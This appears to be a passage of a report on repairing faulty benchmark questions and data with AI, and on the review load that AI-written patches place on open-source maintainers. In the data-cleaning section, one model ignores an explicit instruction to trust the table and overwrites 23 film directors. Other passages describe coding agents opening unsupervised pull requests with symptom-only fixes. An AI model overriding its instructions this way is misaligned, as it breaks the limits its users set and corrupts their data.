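Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Outside reviewers found many wrong answers and unclear questions in it. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later described a corrected version, made in two stages.

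The first stage looked for questions that were usable as they stood. Outside subject experts judged whether the question, the answer and the worked solution were each valid. Several models also attempted each question eight times to test whether they could reproduce the official answer. In-house experts then weighed this evidence and decided which questions passed. They treated the models' results only as a hint, so a question could not pass just because the models agreed with its answer. In total, 668 questions passed.

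In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable. They had to change as little as possible and keep what each question was meant to test. Models could suggest further corrections and check the result for consistency, but in-house experts decided the final version by choosing or combining proposals. One computer science question concerned a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the second model would accept a proposal if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations. The experts changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value.

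This stage produced 1,143 repaired questions. The experts left the other 689 in the dataset, marked as uncertain.

Zhai and colleagues report that models typically scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam. On questions where the repair changed the question or answer, they gained 30 to 40 points. The table gives four models' scores on the text-only questions.

| Model | All questions: original | Corrected | Changed questions: original | Corrected |
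|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |

The two sets of gains imply that the repairs changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the exam. In the other repaired questions, the experts presumably corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The models' ranking stayed the same.

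Higher scores don't prove that the repairs are right, because scores would also rise if the experts had leaned towards the models' answers, which they could see. The experts evidently did more than copy those answers, because the models still got about half of the changed questions wrong. Alibaba's Qwen team helped produce the corrected exam, but its own model gained no more than its rivals. A blind check of a random sample of repaired questions would be stronger evidence, but Zhai and colleagues don't report an error rate from one.

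### Leaving an item marked uncertain

For some of the 689 uncertain questions, none of the available experts could establish the answer. For others, the answer depends on an unstated assumption. Each question has one label for the source of the doubt and another for the kind of specialist who could resolve it.

Forcing the experts to decide on these questions would have hidden their doubt. If they had made their best guess on all 689 and been right 70% of the time, about 207 wrong repairs would have entered the exam marked as verified, making up 8% of its questions. Zhai and colleagues argue that a faulty question distorts every comparison between models, while leaving out a good one only makes the exam smaller. In terms of the earlier cost rule, they consider accepting a wrong repair much more harmful than dropping a correct one.

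Leaving questions out is a bigger problem than that argument suggests, because the doubtful ones are concentrated in certain subjects. Among the questions that failed the first stage, experts were unsure about fewer than 4% of the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but roughly two thirds to three quarters in physics, engineering and the humanities. A score based only on the verified and repaired questions therefore gives more weight to subjects in which answers are easy to check. It also leaves the full exam score uncertain, since a model that gets half of those 1,811 questions right could score anywhere from 36% to 64% on all 2,500, depending on how it does on the rest.

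Reviewers could also use such a category to avoid difficult work. Labeling each case with the kind of specialist it needs reduces this risk because the benchmark's owners then know whom to ask next, but someone still has to consult that specialist.

### When a model rewrites the questions

Having a model rewrite faulty questions without an expert is much cheaper. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tried this on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about common misconceptions. Their tool, also called BenchMarker, uses language models to check each question against 19 rules from education research. For example, the question must be clear, exactly one option must be correct and the wrong options must be plausible.

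Three models received the questions, along with the flaws the tool had found, and were asked to write corrected versions. Before the rewrite, 97% of the questions had at least two flaws. That share fell to 64% with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet, and to 68% with Qwen 235B. The tool also found new flaws in 56% of GPT-5.2's rewrites, 62% of Qwen's and 68% of Claude's.

BenchMarker's own automatic judges produced these figures, and no expert confirmed the new flaws. On benchmark questions, the best single judge matched human annotators on 82% of decisions about the rules, while answering "no flaw" every time would have matched them on 74%. Even rare false alarms add up over 19 rules. Suppose a question broke four rules, a model repaired it perfectly, and the judge wrongly reports a violation for 5% of the rules a question follows. If its mistakes are independent, it would report a new flaw under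 at least one of the other 15 rules in about 54% of such questions. The true rate of new flaws could therefore be much lower than 56 to 68%, although the judges also miss real ones.

The result isn't directly comparable with HLE-Verified either. Most of BenchMarker's rules are about how a question is written, so a question can break several and still have a correct answer key.

Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, also warn that automatic scores don't establish the quality of these rewrites. Moore also worked on BenchMarker. Their review describes a small experiment by Firoozi and colleagues in which a system built on GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions and experts judged the results. The experts considered 17 of the revisions free of writing flaws. Only 14 still tested what the original question was meant to test, and a reviewer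 who reads only the new version could easily approve the other six.

Who judges the repairs also matters. In another study in the review, ten outside evaluators found no significant overall difference between 36 original questions and their revised versions, but four of the study's authors preferred the revisions.

Published benchmark repairs have also fixed one fault and added others. MMLU-Pro made a popular benchmark harder by adding wrong options written by a model. According to BenchMarker's judges, the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but the added option "does not change" means the same thing. The harder version lowered models' scores as intended, but on this question it did so by marking a correct answer wrong.

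### Using models to find faulty questions

Models have been more useful for finding faulty questions than for fixing them. One method doesn't require a model to read the question for faults at all. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked at which models had answered each question correctly. They assumed that a benchmark measures a single ability, so that

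chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty)).

If so, stronger models are more likely to get any given question right, and no two questions should have negatively correlated results. A question that weaker models tend to get right and stronger ones tend to get wrong breaks this pattern, perhaps because its answer key is wrong.

The researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by how suspicious their results looked, and people with relevant knowledge examined the top 50 in each. In the best case, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%). A Thai speaker found a grammar question whose correct option was missing because scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as three. In GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one question gives prices such as $0.25, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

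The method needs results from many different models, ideally 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It can't detect a wrong answer key if every model gives the same correct answer, because they are all marked wrong and the results don't vary. On GSM8K, no single statistic found all the questions an earlier review had marked as faulty. The new review also found 16 faulty questions the earlier one had missed.

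A model can also check the questions directly. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions, and its precision was 98%, meaning people agreed that almost all the questions it flagged were faulty. But about 28 of the roughly 30 faulty questions had grading problems like the one with "$7.00", which are easy to recognise on inspection, so the result is little evidence that a model could spot a wrong answer in advanced physics.

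Results are more mixed on harder material. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models look for contradictions between the instructions, reference solutions and grading scripts of benchmarks for scientific agents. In one task, the instructions asked for molecules in a standard chemical notation, but the grading script checked for drug names. The benchmark's creators confirmed this fault and 11 others, which several rounds of human review had missed.

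On 50 bioinformatics tasks, Tu and colleagues compared five models' findings with 24 problems that experts had identified independently. The best model found 13 of the problems (54%), and the five together found 20 (83%) for under $15. Someone then had to sort the models' 383 findings. Reviewing the 272 that didn't match a known problem took under an hour and turned up five likely faults that the experts hadn't listed. For example, all five models flagged that one reference solution silently dropped two samples. The researchers suggest that the experts missed this because the omission seemed natural to people who knew the reason for it.

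Simple disagreement with the answer key is a weaker signal. In a study of pharmacology exams that Moore and Diana describe, two models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key for only 35% of the faulty questions. Of the questions flagged this way, 55% were faulty. Such flags are useful for choosing what an expert reads, much as He and colleagues gave disputed tutoring remarks to experts, but they don't justify changing the key automatically, since nearly half of those changes would have been to sound questions.

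### Cleaning a database without the right answers

A team cleaning a database faces the same difficulty, with far more items and usually no correct version to check against. An unusual value may be an error or a rare but genuine event, such as a spike in a radiation sensor's readings. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) compared seven systems on financial, medical and radiation data. To measure accuracy, Fadlallah added 30 to 33 errors to each dataset, along with five unusual values that the systems should leave alone.

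The table shows six of the systems. The fixed rules are a separate baseline. From the third row on, each system adds a feature to the one above. The detection score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of errors found.

| System | Detection score | Repairs aimed at a real error | Of those, repairs with the right value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | 0.56 | 77% | 0% |
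| Language model with summary statistics | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Plus tools for running checks | 0.40 | 44% | 3% |
| Plus reference documents | 0.41 | 56% | 0% |
| Plus ranking of those documents | 0.38 | 22% | 0% |
| Plus a conservative repair policy | 0.42 | No repairs | No repairs |

The fixed rules were best at detecting errors and usually changed cells that needed changing, but they never supplied the right value. A team that counted only how many faulty cells were changed would have considered this a success.

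The conservative policy allowed a repair only if the evidence was strong and the change was reversible. Otherwise, the system had to flag the value, leave it alone or refer it to a person. The system made no harmful or unnecessary changes with or without this policy, so the policy brought no measurable gain in safety. It also ended the few repairs that the system had been making, but none of those had contained the right value, so this did little harm to accuracy. However, with the policy, the average run on the original data took 139 seconds instead of 34 and used almost 50% more tokens.

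The effect of escalation is even less clear. On the original data, the conservative system marked 11% of its decisions for human review, compared with 2% without the policy, but the simplest version with summary statistics had also marked 11%. No expert examined these cases, so the experiment can't show whether the system chose the right ones or whether an expert could have resolved them.

All the language-model systems used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and saw at most ten sample records. A current leading model would probably detect more errors, but it would still have trouble correcting them, because about a third of the added errors were deleted values, and the rest of a record often doesn't determine the missing value.

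### Recalling the answer instead of inferring it

Language models sometimes repair data very well on public benchmarks, partly because they already know the facts. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) tested this by replacing the names in public datasets with invented ones, leaving the errors and all other values where they were.

In 190 rows of one film dataset, the year column contains three consecutive years, such as "2014 2015 2016", and the tool has to pick one. The middle year is correct in 167 rows, so always choosing it would be right 88% of the time. With the real film titles, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the right year 91% of the time. With titles made from ordinary English words, it was right only 18% of the time and mostly chose the first year. The three candidates were the same in both versions, so the model had evidently relied on memorized release dates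 and hadn't worked out that the middle year was usually correct.

Other repairs were impossible without outside knowledge. The dataset had the wrong kind of identifier for 190 films, and the model supplied the correct one, from the film database IMDb, for 78. It supplied none for invented films, because nothing in the table indicates what the identifier should be. In a dataset of American hospitals, where an x had replaced some letters and digits, the model's repair score for names and locations fell from 0.88 to 0.16 when made-up syllables replaced the names. Its detection score fell only to 0.73, so it could still detect errors but usually couldn't supply the right value.

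Yang and colleagues found no evidence that the models had memorised the benchmark's rows. Given ten consecutive rows and asked for the next one, the models rarely produced a value that they couldn't have inferred from the pattern. The leading models also did at least as well on new records of real hospitals and films as on the benchmark's own. Their training data seems to have included facts about the hospitals and films themselves, so a new benchmark about other well-known things would have the same problem.

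Scores on public datasets therefore overstate how well a model will repair a company's private records. The online shop's customers don't appear in any model's training data, so repairs to their records will be more like the repairs to the invented films. A team can test for this by replacing the names in a sample of its own data and adding errors whose corrections it knows.

Replacing real names with invented ones doesn't affect every repair. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of 95 damaged hospital names that could be inferred from the limited set of syllables used to build them. Two tools given the whole hospital table, including its repeated records, did almost as well with invented names as with real ones, so more evidence in the input can make up for missing knowledge.

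A model's outside knowledge can also lead it to overwrite data it should keep. The researchers listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed, and gave 56 other films the wrong director too. When asked only to clean the table, the four leading models restored the real director in 68 to 100% of cases, which many users would want. But when the instructions said to trust the table over outside knowledge, Qwen3.8-Max still changed 23 of the 57 directors, while GPT-6.1-Sol changed none. A reviewer who recognised the real director's name would probably approve the change.

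Benchmarks for data repair also have wrong answer keys. In Rayyan, a dataset of medical articles, the supposedly clean version contains dates that a spreadsheet seems to have scrambled, turning 1/1/13 into 1/13/01. Yang and colleagues matched 44 of the altered dates to records in PubMed, a database of medical research. The supposedly faulty version had the right year for 42 of them, while the supposedly clean version had the wrong year for 43. One cleaning tool received credit for 461 repairs, 434 of which reproduced this damage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received no credit for correctly restoring a journal's identification number.

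### Which lessons carry over from code?

The expected-cost rule still applies, but two of its values change. A wrong data repair may do more harm than a wrong patch, because nothing crashes and the mistake can remain for years. Declining to repair often does less harm, because a database can hold a blank with a note and an exam can set a question aside. Both changes favour leaving doubtful items unrepaired. Leaving a blank only works if the programs that use the data check for the note, since a report that treats a blank as zero would create a new error.

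The difference between uncertain and ambiguous repairs also applies to data. The film dataset combines two sources that credit different people, so its owner has to decide which source to follow. Neither a decision by the owner nor closer study of the table will recover a deleted phone number, so someone has to ask the customer.

Reading a proposed repair is less useful for data than for code. A reviewer can follow a patch's logic or run the program, but neither check works on a phone number. The closest equivalent to a test is comparing the value with an independent record, which may not exist. When Yang and colleagues sampled 279 altered cells from the Rayyan dataset, they could match only 152 to a PubMed entry. Auditing a random sample of repairs is still worthwhile, but it may leave many of them unresolved, and the team should report those separately instead of counting them as correct.

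One advantage of data repairs is that many apply the same rule, so a person can review them as a group, as in Guided Data Repair. A reviewer who compared a few of Rayyan's converted dates with the articles could have rejected all 434 date repairs at once.

Undoing a repair to data takes more preparation than undoing one to code. Software projects normally keep every earlier version of their code, but an ordinary database update overwrites the old value, which may be the only evidence of the correct one. Fadlallah's more advanced systems therefore wrote their changes as scripts that preserved the original values, and all 72 scripts ran successfully. Benchmark owners also need to keep old versions, because a score on the original Humanity's Last Exam can't be compared with one on the corrected exam.

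## Who bears the cost of review, and what happens when there is too much of it?

Most of the work of reviewing AI-written repairs falls on people who didn't ask for them. In open-source software, these are the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. When patches arrive faster than maintainers can review them, other contributors wait longer and users live with unfixed bugs and security flaws. Projects tried several remedies in 2026, most of which pass part of the work to someone else. Hardly anyone has measured whether these remedies help.

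### What a review costs

The earlier cost rule used a single value, *r*, for the cost of a review. Reading time is only the most visible part of that cost.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests that an AI had largely written. They also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 67% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in a LeadDev survey said pull requests had become longer. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored that survey.

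Reviewers also have to rebuild the context of a change. Of the 195 people who gave Rahman and colleagues a substantive answer about communication, 38% described missing intent or project knowledge. For example, a submitter might send a patch that disables the online shop's checkout button without mentioning the crash this prevents, and the reviewer would have to find the error log to learn what the patch is for. Rahman and colleagues call such work "reviewability debt". The reviewer spends the time that the submitter saved by not explaining, testing and taking responsibility for the change.

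When there is too much to review, other contributors wait longer. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the query engine Apache DataFusion, says that new pull requests take up so much time that established contributors often wait weeks for a reply. Larger projects, such as improving how database joins are ordered, have also slowed down.

When reviewers wrongly reject a working fix, users go without it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which researchers estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of the patches in that shortfall were presumably bad, so the figure doesn't measure how many good ones the projects turned away.

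Losses of skill and morale are the hardest to measure. Review used to teach newcomers how a project works, but 28% of the same 195 respondents said their comments on AI-written code had become more transactional or less like mentoring. Lamb often gets what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, learns little from them and doubts that the contributors learn much either. Nobody appears to have measured how much skill projects lose this way.

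### Why a backlog grows without limit

If a project receives twelve patches a day and its reviewers can clear ten, the backlog grows by two patches a day. After 100 working days, the backlog is 200 patches and a new patch waits 20 days for review. After 200 days, the backlog is 400 and the wait is 40 days. It keeps growing because the reviewers are already busy all day and a longer queue doesn't make them faster.

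Long waits begin before arrivals reach the limit. Patches come in bursts and some take much longer than others, and reviewers can't save the idle hours of a quiet day for a busy one. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where arrivals and review times vary at random,

average time to a decision = 1 ÷ (patches reviewers can clear per day − patches arriving per day).

| Arrivals per day, if reviewers can clear 10 | Average number of open patches | Average time to a decision |
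|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.9 | 99 | 10 days |
| 12 | Grows by 2 a day | Grows with the backlog |

An increase from 9 to 9.9 patches a day makes the average wait ten times as long.

AI speeds up both writing and reviewing code, but it may speed up writing more. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Those who use AI estimated that it saves them about half of their coding time and over 40% of their reviewing time. If everyone kept working the same hours, halving the writing time would double the number of patches, while a 40% saving in reviewing time would raise review capacity by two thirds. A team whose reviewers had been busy 90% of the time would then receive 8% more patches than it could review. These savings are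 rough estimates, and a 45% saving in reviewing time would be just enough to keep the queue stable.

Review delays also create work because the surrounding code keeps changing while a patch waits. Someone may have to update and retest the patch, and a reviewer may have to read it again.

Real backlogs eventually stop growing, but only because fewer patches arrive, review capacity rises, or patches leave the queue without review. This last happens when contributors give up or maintainers close old requests. Losing a correct patch this way is in effect a false rejection.

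### Apache DataFusion in 2026

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to Lamb's later post, *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. If most of the rise came in the last six or seven weeks, a daily surplus of four or five pull requests opened over those closed would explain it. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

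Lamb believes that most of the new requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review. Some repairs treated only a symptom. Different contributors sent one-off patches for the code that plans subqueries (queries nested inside other queries), and each patch handled one new case but introduced several bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began work on a general design.

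The project made four changes:

- Contributors without write access may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
- Agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close unsupervised ones more quickly.
- A script identifies unusually prolific authors. Maintainers close these authors' requests if they leave comments unanswered or reply with unedited agent output.
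- Automatic tests of a contributor's code now run in the contributor's own copy of the project, which uses that person's allowance of computing time on GitHub.

Moving the tests clearly reduced delays. On some days in the autumn, test jobs had waited more than seven hours to start. After the move, the project's own tests took minutes again. The other changes had no similarly clear effect. On 1 December, Lamb wrote that the number of open requests was still climbing and was unlikely to stop. The limits may have slowed the growth, but we can't tell without a comparable project that had no limits.

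Lamb also asks for changes much more often, including on patches that others have already approved. In one case, a change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before the project merged it. Such requests make the code easier to check and maintain, but each round takes more of a reviewer's time.

### Which patches do reviewers think are worth reading?

Few of the people Rahman and colleagues surveyed would reject a patch just because an AI wrote it. Before starting a detailed review, 67% want the tests to pass, 57% want a clear description and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. The most common reasons for postponing or skipping a review were a vague, generic AI-written description (65%), a very large change that the author hadn't split up (51%) and missing tests for changed behaviour (51%).

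A capable model can supply a clear description and passing tests for a patch its user doesn't understand. The respondents seem to recognise this. When judging a newcomer's AI-written patch, 82% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to first comments, and 81% to good evidence of testing. Only 23% gave as much weight to an active GitHub profile. Lamb, by contrast, gives some priority to accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. The profile is probably a worse signal, but a maintainer can check it in seconds. To judge how someone responds to comments, the maintainer has to start the review.

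The respondents were also stricter with AI-written code that had passed its tests. For a change described as only reorganising code without altering its behaviour, 52% would probably accept a human's version without further explanation, compared with 20% for an AI's. Rahman and colleagues treat this difference as an upper limit, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about human explanation. For security-sensitive code, few would skip the explanation for either a human's change (8%) or an AI's (5%). The survey didn't check these stated preferences against actual reviews.

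In the Linux Foundation survey, maintainers estimated that about a quarter of incoming changes were "low quality or AI-generated", and nearly a third on projects with more than 50 contributors. That category includes good AI-generated patches, so it overstates the share of bad ones. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work, while maintainers of smaller projects named code quality.

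Contributors gave a more favourable picture. Six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. Both accounts could be accurate, because a survey counts each person once, however many patches that person sends. If nine careful people send two patches each and a tenth person, who is careless, sends 50, nearly three quarters of the patches in the maintainer's queue come from the careless contributor.

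The patches may be improving. De Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), de Icaza writes that early AI fixes covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging, but that over the past year the fixes have mostly landed "in the right ballpark". Users who would once have sent only a bug report now send a detailed patch, which documents a real problem even if the code needs work.

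This is one maintainer's impression of one library, with no count of merged or faulty patches. It is consistent with Lamb's experience, since a project that receives a manageable number of requests can welcome a nearly right patch. In an overloaded project, better patches may not shorten the queue, because maintainers still have to read them and can no longer dismiss most of them at a glance.

### Security flaws waiting for a fix

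A delay matters more when the repair closes a security flaw, because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given security researchers access to the company's strongest models so they can find such flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported, or plans to report, to open-source projects.

The security company VulnCheck counted the flaws in the ledger as it stood on 2 November, leaving out duplicates and withdrawn entries (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It found 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, and 193 that Anthropic had not yet reported. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

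On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave a higher figure for the same date, 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Only 217 of the 629 are labelled "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic has an interest in the programme looking successful. The higher figure is probably closer to the number of flaws that maintainers have fixed.

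Some of the gap is due to timing. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), public ledger entries rose from 2,736 to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November, which left many maintainers little time to respond. But the number marked fixed rose by only 15 in the same period.

Not every report is a real flaw. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, and these may include false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of the reports they received. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. In April, curl's lead developer had said that the project no longer received worthless AI security reports and was getting more and more good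 ones, so quality can evidently vary a lot between batches.

In a May update, Anthropic said the bottleneck was people's capacity to confirm flaws, report them, and write and deploy patches, rather than finding the flaws. By October, its researchers and partners had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service sends reports to projects that sign up for them, without a human check first, so maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

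curl has responded to its own flood of reports by passing on some of the risk. Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, as Cornelißen notes. More people can help with a public issue, but attackers can also read it before a fix exists.

Attaching a patch to each report, as Google does with CodeMender, spares maintainers from writing one, but they still have to review it.

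### Patching late or patching in a hurry

On 17 November 2026, a network that US National Security Agency staff use to share classified information went down. ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reports that the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, attributed such failures to institutions patching newly found flaws. He said that taking systems down and restarting them sometimes causes problems. The agency blamed the outage on "scheduled routine maintenance".

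The outage disrupted the NSA for several days. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the agency closed its campus to most employees that evening and staggered their return because logging in put the most strain on the network. The maintenance affected PHP, a common programming language. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

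This case is evidence that installing patches can be risky, but not that AI-written patches are. Matishak reported that nobody outside the agency knew whether an AI had found the flaw, and there is no public evidence that a model wrote the patch or that the patch's code was faulty. If the restart caused the outage, a reviewer reading the patch would probably have missed the problem, while a trial on a copy of the system might have revealed it.

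Whether to spend another day on testing depends on two expected costs. Waiting is worthwhile if

(reduction in the chance of a failure) × (cost of the failure) > (chance of an attack that day) × (harm from the attack).

Suppose a day of testing a patch cuts the chance of a $50,000 outage from 3% to 1%, which saves $1,000 on average. Suppose also that a successful attack would cost $500,000. If attackers are already using the flaw and have a 1% chance of success each day, waiting a day costs $5,000 on average, so the team should install the patch now. If the system is hard to reach and the daily chance is 0.01%, waiting costs $50 and the test is worth it.

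Attackers use few of the known flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. This suggests that installing every patch at once is a poor use of limited testing time. Any particular flaw could still be exploited, though, since nobody knows in advance which ones attackers will choose, and publication can draw their attention. After the outage, US senator Mark Warner said that AI now finds flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch many at once, on systems not built for that pace.

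Delays also add up when software consists of many components. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, that each component may need its own patch and release, one after another. If a fix has to pass through four projects and waits two weeks in each, users get it after eight weeks.

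### Who pays for each remedy?

A limit of three open requests per contributor makes people decide which of their patches matter most. It delays productive contributors who have more than three good fixes, even if their work is better than everyone else's. It also doesn't cap the number of contributors, so if 200 newcomers each open three requests, the project has 600 to review. Contributors can presumably also get around the limit with extra accounts. DataFusion's experience is the best available test, but it doesn't separate the limit's effect from that of the other changes.

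When projects require submitters to review their own patches first, some of the work goes back to the person who created it. Such rules are becoming more common. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. It is difficult to prove that a contributor has reviewed a patch, because they can tick a box without reading anything or have a model answer the reviewer's questions. A sincere review may also fail, as it did for most of the students who received misleading patches.

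Disclosure rules can also penalise honest people. De Icaza submitted a small bug fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed the use of AI. The fix had already worked in production, but Godot rejected it under its AI policy, so de Icaza's team keeps it in its own copy of the engine, along with dozens of other improvements. About one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey never mention AI use, and a strict policy gives them a reason to stay silent. According to another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, projects with explicit AI policies see more disclosure and fuller discussion during review, but this is a correlation, and fuller discussion may mean more work for maintainers.

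Paying reviewers shifts the cost of review to whoever funds them. By November, Anthropic's paid security partners had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws, about 17%, and Anthropic still had confirmed flaws that it lacked the capacity to report. Paid outsiders can establish that a flaw exists, but a maintainer still has to decide whether a fix suits the project. Training someone else to make that decision also takes maintainers' time.

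Many projects couldn't afford to pay reviewers. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts DataFusion and many other projects, took in about $2.4 million in 2024. If each review took an hour and cost $100, reviewing DataFusion's 500 open pull requests once would cost $50,000, or 2% of that income, and new requests would keep arriving. Companies that use the software or send the patches could more easily pay, but most users of open-source software pay nothing. Nobody appears to have compared the backlogs of similar projects with and without paid reviewers.

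The evidence for automatic screening is stronger. Google's filters cut the number of failed patches that developers had to read, but at strict settings they also discarded most of the good ones. That hurts the people who wrote them and the users who needed them. Screening also costs money. Before reading a patch, De Icaza personally pays to have Claude and ChatGPT review it, and says these reviews find problems that would take hours to trace by hand.

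Screening saves less time if people check its results, as 74% of LeadDev's respondents always or usually do, but it becomes risky if they stop checking. Lamb has seen more maintainers approve patches apparently just because an agent approved them, and says this has made the code worse.

Merging low-risk fixes without review spares reviewers from reading them, but users are then the first to encounter any mistakes, and on-call engineers have to repair them. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that the company merges most of its own low-risk changes this way, and that engineers who ship risky changes without asking for review lose the privilege of skipping it until their record improves. CodeRabbit gave no failure rates, and Meta's good results come only from its safest changes.

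Most teams would struggle to merge low-risk fixes safely without review. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production. A team that doesn't track these defects can't tell whether the fixes it merged without review were low-risk.

Until at least early 2026, open-source projects were moving towards more review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% around May 2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written ones. If projects want to merge more fixes unread, they will have to decide who is accountable for failures. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges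 it. Only 14% of respondents named the person who approved the change, while 48% named the person who requested it.
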